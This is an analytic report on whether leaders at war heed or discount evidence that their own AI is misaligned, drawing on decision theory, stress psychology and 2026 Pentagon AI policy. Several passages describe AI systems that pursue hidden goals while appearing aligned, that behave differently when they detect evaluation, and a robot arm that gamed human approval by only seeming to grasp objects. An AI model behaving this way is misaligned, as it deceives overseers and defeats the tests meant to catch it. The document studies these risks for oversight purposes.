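# Does facing an enemy make leaders more alert to warnings, including warnings about their own AI?

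## What the dispute is about and how leaders can err

In the disputed case, a government at war relies on an AI system to sort its intelligence and propose targets. Its own testers report, with evidence, that the system may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue aims neither its developers nor its users intended, possibly while appearing to cooperate. The leaders have to choose between withdrawing the system in the middle of the war and continuing to use it. A common claim is that they would keep using it because they are under pressure from the enemy and the warning is inconvenient. Others expect danger to make leaders more careful, or so suspicious that they wrongly conclude a sound system is misaligned.

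The warning in this example is invented, but a similar reliance on AI occurred in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though by late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in this war had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. If that is right, Minab was a case of people relying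 too much on AI, which is a different problem from misalignment.

Here, a misaligned system is one with aims of its own that differ from what its makers and users wanted. A system that errs because its map is out of date is mistaken but not misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review supported by more than 30 nations, uses a wider definition that also includes goals that conflict with the intentions of society (quoted in Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*). Under that definition, a targeting system could obey its army perfectly and still be misaligned. The narrower definition fits the dispute better because the dispute is about whether leaders would notice that a system does not serve them.

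Credible warnings about their own AI already reach the people who run AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns in internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI therefore heeded a warning while under competitive pressure. But it stopped the model before any customer depended on it, and delaying a product is a much smaller loss than leaving an army unable to see its enemy.

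### Discounting and vigilance

The discounting thesis is the claim that leaders facing an enemy give warnings about their own AI less weight than the evidence deserves. Episodes like Pearl Harbor made it plausible. In December 1941, the intelligence chief of Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the American fleet there, told him that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu. The carriers were steaming towards him. Janis recounts in *Groupthink* that Kimmel's circle had convinced itself that Japan would never dare to attack Pearl Harbor.

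Janis, a psychologist, concluded from this and similar fiascos that close-knit groups under intense stress build shared rationalizations to discount warnings. If an admiral's staff can laugh off the threat of enemy carriers, a war cabinet can presumably dismiss a memo about its own useful AI system. That is a large inference, though, because Kimmel's warnings concerned the enemy, and he could have heeded them without giving up a weapon.

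Stress may do other things to judgement besides this. Janis and Mann (1977), in *Decision making*, set out a theory of how people choose under stress, and R2 Resilience's *Decision Making* (2022) gives a short account of the five patterns in it. They are easiest to see in the case of the testers' report:

- A leader may take no notice and carry on as before (unconflicted adherence).
- A leader may pull the system because the adviser with the firmest recommendation said so (unconflicted change).
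- A leader may put the matter off until after the offensive, or hand it to somebody else (defensive avoidance).
- A frightened leader may seize on whatever brings relief soonest, such as switching off every AI system the army has, without looking at the alternatives (hypervigilance).
- A leader may search for the relevant information, including the unwelcome kind, and weigh it without bias before choosing (vigilance).

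Hypervigilance here means alarmed and indiscriminate attention to signs of danger, with poor sorting of true signs from false ones. It can look like vigilance from the outside, since hypervigilant and vigilant leaders both clearly take the danger seriously. Vigilance is a way of deciding and does not determine what the leader decides. A vigilant leader may read the test logs, question the testers for an afternoon, and then keep the system running.

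According to the theory, people are most vigilant under moderate stress and less so when stress is very low or very high. An enemy would then make leaders more alert, but only up to a point. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested the theory with questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants or were planning to. Of four measures of vigilance, only the number of alternatives the executives considered followed the predicted curve, and only weakly. Questionnaires about factory decisions are weak evidence either way about leaders at war, but the result is still a reason not to treat the curve as settled.

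### Four outcomes and two kinds of attention

A warning is either true or false, and leaders either heed it or ignore it. That leaves four outcomes.

| | The AI is misaligned (true warning) | The AI is sound (false warning) |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders heed the warning** | They remove a real danger | They give up a useful system for nothing |
| **Leaders ignore the warning** | A misaligned system stays in the war | They keep a useful system |

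Ignoring a true warning leaves more evidence than heeding a false one. A disaster may follow an ignored warning, and then an inquiry and books. If leaders shelve a sound system because of a false warning, nobody can easily show afterwards that it was sound. Even a true warning can look unnecessary once leaders heed it, because the harm never happens. A list of famous disasters such as Pearl Harbor therefore overstates how often leaders ignore good warnings, though nobody knows by how much.

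The table also shows an ambiguity in the idea that an enemy makes leaders "pay attention". In an invented example, leaders receive 100 warnings in peacetime, of which 20 are true and 80 are false. They act on 10 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones. During a war they receive a similar 100 and act on 16 of the true ones. Whether they have become better judges depends on how many of the false ones they now act on.

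If they still act on only 8 false warnings, their discrimination, or ability to tell true warnings from false ones, has improved. If they now act on 26 false warnings, they have only lowered their action threshold, which is the probability of danger above which they act. The standard model of signal detection treats the evidence behind true and false warnings as two overlapping bell curves. In that model, leaders who act on 16 true and 26 false warnings have about the same skill as leaders who act on 10 true and 8 false ones, but are willing to act on weaker evidence.

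Leaders caught 16 dangers in both versions of the war, so anyone who counts only those may conclude that the enemy made them more alert in both. A historical case or an experiment can support that conclusion only if it also shows what the leaders did with false warnings. Vigilance, where it works, makes leaders better at telling real warnings from false ones. Hypervigilance lowers their threshold for accepting any warning, and may well make them worse at telling the two apart because frightened people judge evidence badly.

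Leaders would find it hard to tell true warnings about misaligned AI from false ones. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted for AI the "indications and warning" method that intelligence services use to watch for an attack. The signs they list include systems that behave differently when they detect an evaluation and systems that pursue hidden goals while appearing aligned. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence about an AI that might recognise the test than about a rifle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree on whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it gained control, and that the likelihood of a misaligned superintelligence remains controversial. Wartime leaders would be working with a rough probability, and honest advisers could give them quite different estimates.

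### The threshold rule

The right threshold depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. Let F be the extra loss from acting on a false warning, and M the extra loss from ignoring a true one, compared with making the right choice in the same situation. Let p be the probability that the system is misaligned, given all the evidence.

Leaders who act on the warning err only if it is false, so their expected loss is (1 − p)F. Leaders who ignore it err only if it is true, so their expected loss is pM. Acting is the better choice when

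pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and so the rule is to act when

**p > F / (F + M).**

The threshold for acting on a warning depends only on how harmful the two errors are relative to each other. If a war makes both errors ten times as harmful, the threshold stays the same. Higher stakes in war are therefore not, by themselves, a reason to act on a warning or to ignore it.

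The following numbers are invented too. The last two columns give the expected loss from each choice when the probability of misalignment is 0.20.

| Situation | F | M | Threshold | Loss if leaders act | Loss if they ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| War in which withdrawing the AI is costly | 6 | 14 | 0.30 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| War in which sabotage is the greater cost | 2 | 38 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

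In peace, the government can withdraw the system and lose little if the warning proves false, since work would only be slower for a while. It should act once the probability of misalignment reaches one in five. In the second row, the army relies on the system to fight, and withdrawing it needlessly might lose a battle. Leaders should therefore require three times the peacetime probability before they act, even though a misaligned system would do more harm than in peace (M rises from 9 to 14). In the third row, the army has an older method to fall back on, but a system that turned on its users at the wrong moment could lose the war, so leaders should act at half the peacetime probability.

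War can thus raise or lower a rational threshold, so a high threshold is not by itself evidence of bias. The discounting thesis is about how much weight leaders give to the evidence, which cannot be inferred from their decision alone. Leaders who put the chance of misalignment at one in five may keep the system because withdrawing it would be too damaging, without discounting the evidence at all. But if leaders facing the same evidence persuade themselves that the chance is only one in fifty, they have discounted it, even if the harm from withdrawal would have justified keeping the system anyway.

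Leaders can also deceive themselves about what they would lose by giving up the AI, most simply by believing that the army could not manage a week without it. There has been one partial test of how large F really is. In 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts the use of its products. The dispute was over contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and nobody had warned that the models were misaligned. But the armed forces still had to remove a deeply embedded AI from their systems during the war with Iran.

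According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael had an incentive to make the change sound easy, but he also conceded that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". His concession matters for the formula because F depends partly on earlier choices. A government that keeps a second system ready can reasonably act on weaker warnings about its main one, though the benefit is smaller if the second system may have the same fault.

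M can also change for a reason unrelated to how anyone perceives a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) models a race to deploy very advanced AI and finds that a "warning shot", a limited disaster, would change the race very little unless it led to new rules that altered the players' payoffs. The harm from a catastrophe reduces the payoffs for going first and for following by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is better. In the terms used here, if the rival will release something just as dangerous whatever we do, heeding the warning prevents little harm, so M is small and the threshold rises towards certainty. That result depends on the model's assumption that a catastrophe harms a country just as much when the rival goes first. It fits a runaway superintelligence better than a targeting system that harms only the army using it.

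So far the choice has been between withdrawing the system and carrying on. Doctors use much the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill, but they can also order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of illness. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is. A government could likewise restrict the AI to minor tasks while it investigates, or have people redo a sample of the AI's work. War may narrow the range in which testing is worthwhile, because a three-week test does more harm during an offensive. The range may also narrow if the AI can detect that it is being tested.

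Leaders need less evidence to start monitoring an AI than to drop it in mid-war. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a five percent probability of the worst case, in which people can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI does, should make the risk a national priority. Five percent would be the right threshold for dropping an AI in mid-war only if ignoring a true warning did at least 19 times as much harm as heeding a false one. It is easy to defend as a threshold for paying attention and setting up monitoring, since little is lost if the alarm proves false. Their scale of warning levels runs from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental loss of control. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, while level 4 already includes measurable harm. Waiting for level 4 before even investigating would make sense only if the balance of harms were very unusual,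 so it would be fair to suspect leaders who did this of bias.

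## Three positions on what an enemy does to judgement

Psychologists, historians and defence analysts disagree about how an enemy affects a leader's judgement. Some expect leaders to cling to the tools they are fighting with and explain away bad news about them. Others expect danger to make leaders search harder and judge better. A third group thinks danger makes leaders suspicious of enemies, supposed traitors and outside suppliers, so that they overlook a fault that arose inside their own system. Few of them had misaligned AI in mind, so this report extends their arguments by applying them to it.

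### Janis and Mann's four questions

Under Janis and Mann's conflict theory of decision-making, the source of the five patterns described earlier, a leader may either cling or search, depending on the circumstances. The "conflict" is within one person, who wants both to accept and to reject a course of action. In Tait's summary, this conflict causes stress, which grows with the number and importance of the goals the person expects to sacrifice. When a new threat appears, stress also grows with their commitment to the present course. A minister who has told parliament that the AI is winning the war will therefore find the testers' report harder to bear than one who never liked the system.

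Four questions then determine how the person decides:

1. Are the risks serious if I carry on as before? If not, the leader carries on.
2. Are the risks serious if I change? If not, the leader switches to the most obvious alternative without much thought.
3. Can I realistically hope to find something better? If not, the leader stops looking and avoids the subject (defensive avoidance).
4. Do I have time to search and deliberate? If not, the leader becomes hypervigilant. If so, the leader becomes vigilant.

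Janis and Mann built the theory largely on studies of people who had heard warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids or severe illness. A reviewer, Aldag, objected in 1980 that nearly all their well-supported cases involved far more stress than managers normally face. That objection has less force for a war cabinet, although its members, unlike people warned of a flood, may be deciding about a danger that mostly threatens others. Janis and Mann also relied on past failures, such as Kimmel's at Pearl Harbor, which they interpreted themselves with the theory already in mind.

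In a 1979 study by Brecher, which Tait describes, two coders analysed accounts of Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973. Brecher concluded that decision-makers considered alternatives more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level, and less carefully once it became intense. Two crises in one country are a small sample, but the pattern matches what Janis and Mann predicted.

### Leaders trust the tools they have

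Suppose the testers' report arrives in the middle of an offensive. The AI may be hostile, but withdrawing it may leave the army blind. If leaders see no third option, Janis and Mann expect them to choose the one that seems less bad and then avoid reminders of its dangers. They may also put the decision off, hand it to somebody else, or "bolster" their choice by exaggerating its good consequences and playing down the bad ones. A leader who keeps the AI may decide that the testers have never seen a battle, that the system's odd behaviour was a quirk of the test, and that the system has saved hundreds of lives anyway.

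The enemy contributes to this in two ways. Fighting makes it risky to switch the system off, so leaders can't treat that as the safe choice. It also uses up the time and spare capacity they might have used to find an alternative, which weakens the hope that would keep them searching.

A group may do no better than a single leader. *Anxiety and defective decision making*, a theoretical paper, defends Janis's idea that anxiety pushes groups into agreeing too early unless something counteracts it. A minister who has doubts about the AI may keep quiet because everyone else seems sure.

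Leaders may also put speed ahead of caution deliberately, with no anxiety involved. The US defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, adopted such a policy shortly before the war with Iran. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. In the sentence that critics quote most, he concluded that the department had to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment". He then ordered his AI office to start measuring how quickly its main projects deployed their systems.

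It isn't clear what Hegseth meant by "alignment". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that he didn't define the word. The department's own lexicon uses it for how well AI models represent human preferences or values, which is broader than whether a system has aims of its own. CNAS takes the sentence to be about AI alignment, which is the natural reading in a document on AI.

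But Hegseth repeated the line in a speech that month, straight after complaining about staffing and committee cycles that last months or years (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). A listener could have taken "imperfect alignment" to mean that offices had not yet agreed with one another. In the memorandum, Hegseth never mentioned an AI that pursues its own aims. The line is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon considered that danger and chose to accept it.

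Hegseth's remark about testing is also ambiguous. He said that barriers to data sharing, test and evaluation, and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Taken literally, this is a complaint about whatever holds up testing, and someone who wanted more tests could agree with it. But the rest of the speech suggests that he saw testing itself as a barrier. He announced a team with authority to waive any requirement not in statute, and he told officials who wanted to block progress that they could work somewhere else. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the official news report of the speech, described the aim as "eliminating naysayers". A tester with evidence of misalignment might well wonder whether they would be treated as a naysayer.

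Hegseth also told his staff in the memorandum to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war", and he wanted the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum came seven weeks before the war with Iran began.

There is a serious argument for fielding AI without long testing first. Hegseth said that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a wartime arms race, and that a department which never accepts failure never learns. He wanted constant use in the field instead of long testing, with feedback within days and rapid updates. An army that gives soldiers AI early may find more of its faults than one that keeps it in a laboratory. In terms of the threshold rule, Hegseth was arguing that F, the loss from acting on a false warning, is large because needless delay leads to deaths.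 A leader can hold that view and still believe everything in the testers' report.

Hegseth stated the comparison as a general rule, before seeing the evidence on any particular system. But whether the risks of delay outweigh the risks of misalignment depends partly on how likely misalignment is, which differs between systems and changes when testers report their findings. Leaders who give the same answer whether that probability is one in a hundred or one in two are not applying a threshold.

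Feedback from the field also works best on faults that users can see. CNAS gives the example of a robotic arm that engineers trained to grasp objects, using approval from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. More feedback from those viewers would have reinforced this behaviour.

People who expect leaders to neglect warnings can also point to how little effort the Pentagon put into checking its use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Slow hiring could explain some of the vacancies.

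In a June memorandum, President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. He also called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that he neither named an office to ensure this nor directed any money to it.

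### Danger sharpens judgement

Those who expect danger to improve judgement can start from the same theory. Janis and Mann expect vigilance when every option carries serious risk, the leader hopes to find a better one, and there is time to look for it. War easily meets the first condition. In peacetime a minister may keep or drop the AI without thought, because neither choice seems to risk much. In war, either choice could lose a battle if it is wrong, so leaders have a strong reason to find out whether to keep the AI.

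Janis and Mann listed seven things that vigilant people do, and each can be done more or less well. With the testers' report in front of them, vigilant leaders would:

- look for options between keeping the AI and dropping it, such as confining it to supply work;
- consider everything they want to achieve, beyond the present offensive;
- weigh the costs and risks of each option;
- seek new information, perhaps by ordering a second test;
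- take in expert judgement that goes against their first preference;
- go back over the options they had rejected;
- prepare for their choice to go wrong, for example by keeping a team of human analysts ready to take over.

People who face a serious risk without hope turn to avoidance instead of searching carefully. *Coping with serious threat*, a study of how people decide whether to support alternatives to the nuclear arms race, also treats hope of a good decision as a precondition for a careful search.

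A government can give its future leaders reason to hope by preparing alternatives. Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1, 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most secret networks to eight. With a spare supplier, acting on a false alarm does less harm, as the threshold rule showed. If Janis and Mann are right, having a spare also makes leaders more willing to look at the evidence, because they no longer have to choose between a suspect AI and none.

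Time is harder to supply. Tait cites a simulation of business decisions in which executives and students searched for less information under time pressure, and groups performed worse. A cabinet might be vigilant if it has a week to decide about its AI, but not if it has ten minutes.

The other argument that an enemy sharpens judgement is that armed forces need weapons that work. CNAS recalls that in 1991 a software error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied servicemen. Incidents like these drove decades of investment in testing, and CNAS expects the advantage in military AI to go to whoever can deploy systems "they can actually rely on". The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes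 a similar case for systems that meet defined standards and do not behave erratically in operations.

Kane and Chaudhry also give commanders a practical reason to test models. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, its operators learn to distrust it and bypass it in the field. Skipping tests to speed up adoption may therefore slow it down. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, though that alone doesn't show that too little testing was the cause.

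This reasoning is most convincing where soldiers can see the failure, as when a missile battery shoots down friendly aircraft. But according to CNAS, a misaligned AI may do well in testing because its wrong aim happens to produce the right behaviour there, and making it more capable may make it more dangerous. Soldiers could reasonably come to trust such a system because it had always worked.

Both sides can cite an incident from the spring of 2026. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) relays a CNN report in which sources said an analyst had asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military. Aircraft were already in the air and troops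 were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely and found that the report was false.

The chatbot had made an ordinary error and showed no sign of having its own aims, but people had trusted it enough to launch aircraft. Somebody checked before the boarding, but Ornedo does not explain why, so we can't tell from the incident whether the danger prompted the check.

### Danger misdirects suspicion

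Leaders may become more alert and still misjudge where the danger lies. Scholars of threat inflation study how people come to present or perceive a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list exaggerated hostility among the misperceptions that armed forces sometimes spread, and give the German military before 1914 and the Soviet military in the Cold War as examples. The notes also list scholars on both sides of the question, so this claim about armed forces is not settled.

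In a passage quoted in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon proposed that leaders with peaceful intentions assume everyone can see those intentions, and so do little to reassure a rival. In their account, the rival, who may be just as peaceful, sees hostility that isn't there and responds with hostility.

Kahneman and Renshon also describe "reactive devaluation", in which people judge a proposal by who made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace plan when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Leaders may treat warnings about AI this way. They might accept a report from their own testers but dismiss an identical one from a foreign laboratory or a company in a legal dispute with the government. They might also be too quick to believe an accusation against a supplier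 they already dislike.

Historians of counterintelligence find a related problem inside secret services. In a mole hunt, such as the one James Angleton led at the CIA, officers search their own staff and sources for an enemy agent. Their suspicion turns inward, but they are still looking for the enemy. A skilled mole would behave like a loyal officer, so loyal behaviour does little to clear anyone. This differs from hypervigilance because mole hunters can be calm and thorough for years and still pursue the wrong people.

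Leaders could easily make the same mistake about an AI that works against its users. An enemy may have tampered with it, or training may have given it the wrong aim by accident. CNAS notes that the two can look alike. Leaders who think about the enemy every day would probably suspect tampering first. They might then fire a blameless engineer and switch to another company's model. If that model had acquired a similar fault in training, they would wrongly feel safer.

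Enemies do try to sabotage one another's systems, so suspecting them in wartime is often reasonable. A search for sabotage could even uncover misalignment by accident, since CNAS finds that many of the same tools detect both. But investigators who check only for enemy tampering may find none and declare the system safe. They have a better chance of finding the fault, whatever caused it, if they ask whether the system does what its users want.

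### Where the positions part

Each view leads to a different prediction about what a war cabinet would do with the testers' report.

| What danger does | If the AI is misaligned | If the AI is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Makes leaders trust their tools | They explain the report away and keep the AI | They keep the AI without really checking it |
| Sharpens judgement | They investigate, then restrict or withdraw the AI | They investigate and keep the AI |
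| Misdirects suspicion | They look for a saboteur or blame the supplier, and may miss the fault | They may drop the AI if they already distrust its supplier |

More than one view could be right about the same government, which might deliberate carefully in the first week of a war and avoid the subject by the tenth. The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Does anxiety make people search better? According to affective intelligence theory, anxiety interrupts habit and prompts people to seek new information. That would help with a misaligned AI only if they also sought information they didn't want to find.
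- Did danger produce careful judgement in the best-documented crisis? During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the advisers he convened as the ExComm faced serious risks in every option and had several days to decide. If they deliberated badly even then, it is hard to expect better from a government under bombardment.
- Can suspicion find the right target? If frightened officials mostly accuse loyal colleagues and honest suppliers, more suspicion would do little to expose a misaligned AI.
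- Do soldiers trust machines too much? Some may follow a machine's bad advice (automation bias), while others may reject its good advice (algorithm aversion). Leaders who hear about the AI from its operators would inherit either error.
- Whose AI do leaders suspect? A government could search its networks for Chinese software every night and never ask whether the system choosing its own targets had aims of its own.

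## Whether anxiety makes people look for unwelcome information

Political psychologists have spent more than thirty years testing whether anxious people look for information, mostly by studying voters in election campaigns. Their main theory, affective intelligence theory, offers the best reason to expect that an enemy would make a minister more willing to read the testers' report. But the pooled evidence for the theory is weak, and much of it concerns how much people read rather than whether they read unwelcome information, which is what matters in a war cabinet.

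### Two emotional systems

Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen set out the full theory in 2000, and *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning* (Graf, Donath and colleagues, 2024) outlines it briefly. In this theory, one emotional system, the disposition system, supports habits. As long as things go as expected, voters feel comfortable with their usual party and vote for it without studying the candidates. The other, the surveillance system, monitors for novelty and threat. When something new or dangerous turns up, voters become anxious, which interrupts the habit. They stop relying on party loyalty and look for up-to-date information to base their decision on.

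A minister who has approved the AI's target list every morning for six months is acting from habit too. The theory implies that if the testers' report makes the minister anxious, they will stop signing and ask for the test logs. The theory doesn't limit this search to good news. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Emotional Citizen* gives the hopeful view that anxious citizens rely less on old convictions and process information in a "relatively even-handed manner". If this were true of ministers, anxiety would help them tell true warnings from false ones and make them readier to act.

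### What anxious voters did

In the first major test, *Anxiety, Enthusiasm, and the Vote*, Marcus and MacKuen (1993) used surveys of American voters. They found that anxious voters paid more attention to presidential campaigns, learned more and relied less on habitual cues when they voted. Enthusiasm made voters more interested and involved, and strongly affected which candidate they preferred. Learning meant knowledge of policy positions, according to an early draft by Graf and colleagues. That is a better measure than asking people whether they feel well informed. But surveys of feelings and knowledge can't show by themselves that the anxiety came before the learning.

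Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues (2008) suspected that anxiety played a role in learning that other negative emotions, such as anger, did not. They tested this with experiments in *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?* A university press release, *Powerful emotions affect how voters seek political information* (2008), describes the set-up. Questions on a computer made people anxious, angry or enthusiastic, or kept them calm. They could then look up information online about George W. Bush and John Kerry, the 2004 presidential candidates.

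In the first experiment, all three emotional groups reported more interest in the campaign than the calm group, and anxiety had the largest effect on how much attention people said they would pay. But according to the press release, all three groups then spent less time on the information. *Emotional Responses Shape the Substance of Information Seeking under Conditions of Threat*, by Coan, Merolla and colleagues, describes the same study but mentions a shorter search only for angry people. On either account, at least some of the people who reported more interest spent less time on the information.

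People who read less did not necessarily learn less. Graf and colleagues count the 2008 study among those in which anxiety went with greater knowledge, and perhaps anxious people made better use of their reading time. But what people said differed from what they did, so a war cabinet's statements of concern would be weak evidence that it was seeking information. Every minister could be on record calling the testers' report deeply concerning without any of them having opened it.

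### Whether the anxiety came first

In 2008 the political scientists Ladd and Lenz proposed simpler explanations for the survey results. *Reassessing the Role of Anxiety in Information Seeking* (Williams, 2008), a master's thesis, sets out their case. The surveys had measured anxiety by asking people how their own party's candidate made them feel. Suppose a Democrat says that the Democratic candidate frightens her, and she then votes Republican. Affective intelligence theorists would say that anxiety led her to look at the facts instead of relying on habit.

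Ladd and Lenz saw two other possibilities. The voter may vote against the candidate because he frightens her, without reading anything (they called this affect transfer). Or she may already have disliked him, and her dislike may cause the fear she reports (endogenous affect). A general who never wanted the AI could likewise express alarm at the testers' report and vote to withdraw the system. The general would seem vigilant but would have voted the same way without the report.

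Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, replied that Ladd and Lenz had taken too narrow a view of both the theory and the evidence. A better test is to make people anxious on purpose and see what changes. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* (2016) reports such an experiment on a national sample of American adults in autumn 2013, a turbulent time for President Obama. The researchers induced an emotion and then asked people what they liked and disliked about him. Anxious people brought up more recent matters, while enthusiastic people brought up long-standing ones. As a result, anxious Democrats felt more torn about their own president.

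This is some of the best evidence that anxiety can make people face bad news about their own side. Reverse causation can't explain it, because the experimenters caused the anxiety. But the Democrats were remembering bad news, not looking for it, and the effect was concentrated among those who had seen the most newspaper coverage. Anxiety might likewise help a minister recall a worrying briefing, but only if someone had given the minister one.

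Williams also found a flaw in how the theory's founders had tested whether anxiety makes people seek information. They had used interviews with the same people at two points in 1980, and compared anxiety at one point with the change in information seeking over time. But people who were anxious throughout could have been reading heavily the whole time. Williams used a similar set of interviews from 2000 to 2002 and compared changes in anxiety with changes in information seeking. He left out anger and used fear of conventional and nuclear war instead of feelings about candidates. Those fears are much closer to the fear of an enemy.

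People whose fear of war had grown sought more information, mainly from sources that were easy to reach. The attacks of September 11, 2001 fell between the interviews. Williams saw them as a natural experiment because they frightened almost everybody, but they also filled the news, and the television news audience doubled within a week. Some people may have become both more frightened and better informed because they watched the same broadcasts. Williams concluded that better tests were still needed to show whether fear led people to seek information or the reverse.

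Anxiety can also break a habit without making people look for information. Schoen (2010), in *Die Wirtschaftskrise Angst und politische Urteilsbildung*, surveyed a random sample of Germans around the 2009 federal election. Anxiety about the economic crisis did not make them more interested in politics, and it had no sizeable effect on how much they followed the media or talked about politics. But party loyalty had less influence on the votes of very anxious people. A minister who reacted this way would stop trusting the AI without asking for the logs, which is closer to hypervigilance than to vigilance.

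### Threatening news and trusted protectors

Even if anxiety makes people search for information, their search may be biased. In *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, Albertson and Gadarian (2015) argue that anxious citizens want to learn but are attracted to threatening news. In a 2007 experiment, they asked people to write about what worried them about immigration and then watched which news stories the participants chose. Anxious people chose more stories about immigration than others did and favoured those that linked immigrants to crime or undeserved benefits. They were also more likely to remember these stories and agree with them.

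Party loyalty affected what people took from their reading. In *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, the last chapter of the same book, Albertson and Gadarian report that anxious Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to read the threatening stories, but only the anxious Republicans were more likely to recall and accept them. This finding fits poorly with affective intelligence theory, which holds that anxiety weakens party loyalty.

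A search that favours alarming news can leave people worse informed than a shorter, balanced one. Suppose there are twenty independent reports on the AI, ten alarming and ten reassuring. Each alarming report triples the odds that the system is misaligned, and each reassuring report divides them by three. A minister who starts with a probability of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4, would still be at 0.20 after reading all twenty, or after reading just one of each kind.

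An anxious minister instead chooses four alarming reports and two reassuring ones. The odds rise ninefold to 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69. That is well above the 0.30 threshold in the earlier example of a war in which withdrawing the AI is harmful. The minister has read three times as much as a colleague who read one of each, and may now withdraw a sound system needlessly. A minister who remembered choosing the alarming reports could correct for it, but frightened people may not stop to do so.

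Albertson and Gadarian also found that anxious people put more trust in whoever seems able to protect them. In two studies of public health, anxiety raised trust in doctors and health agencies and did not lower trust in anyone, including the tax authorities and the Federal Reserve. On immigration, anxious people of both parties trusted Republican politicians more and Democrats less; the public thought the Republican Party was better able to handle the issue. Such trust can be misplaced. Albertson and Gadarian cite parents who feared autism and trusted Andrew Wakefield, whose study linking it to a childhood vaccine was later debunked.

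These findings suggest that a minister's response to the testers' report depends on what the minister fears. A minister who fears the AI would be drawn to the report and would probably trust the testers. One who fears tonight's air raid would instead read about the raid and trust the commander in charge of air defence, who may depend on the AI and want to keep it. Both ministers are anxious, so an experimenter who asked only how anxious they felt couldn't tell them apart.

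The strongest evidence that anxious people consult sources they normally avoid comes from Russia during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Anxiety and Information Seeking in an Autocracy*, Pop-Eleches, Robertson and Rosenfeld surveyed 1,250 people online in late 2020 and a nationally representative sample face to face in 2021. In the second survey, they also induced anxiety experimentally, taking care not to give people new information. They then offered articles about COVID from different parts of the Russian media and recorded which ones people asked for.

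Anxious people wanted more information and turned to new sources, including those of the opposing political camp. Opponents of the government consumed more state media, and its supporters consumed more independent media that criticised it. People had to request the articles, which is better evidence than their saying they followed the news. But the researchers did not test whether people learned anything from the articles or weighed them fairly, and all the articles were about what frightened people. The finding suggests that a minister afraid of the AI might listen to an outside laboratory or a foreign expert, but it is weaker evidence about a minister afraid of the enemy.

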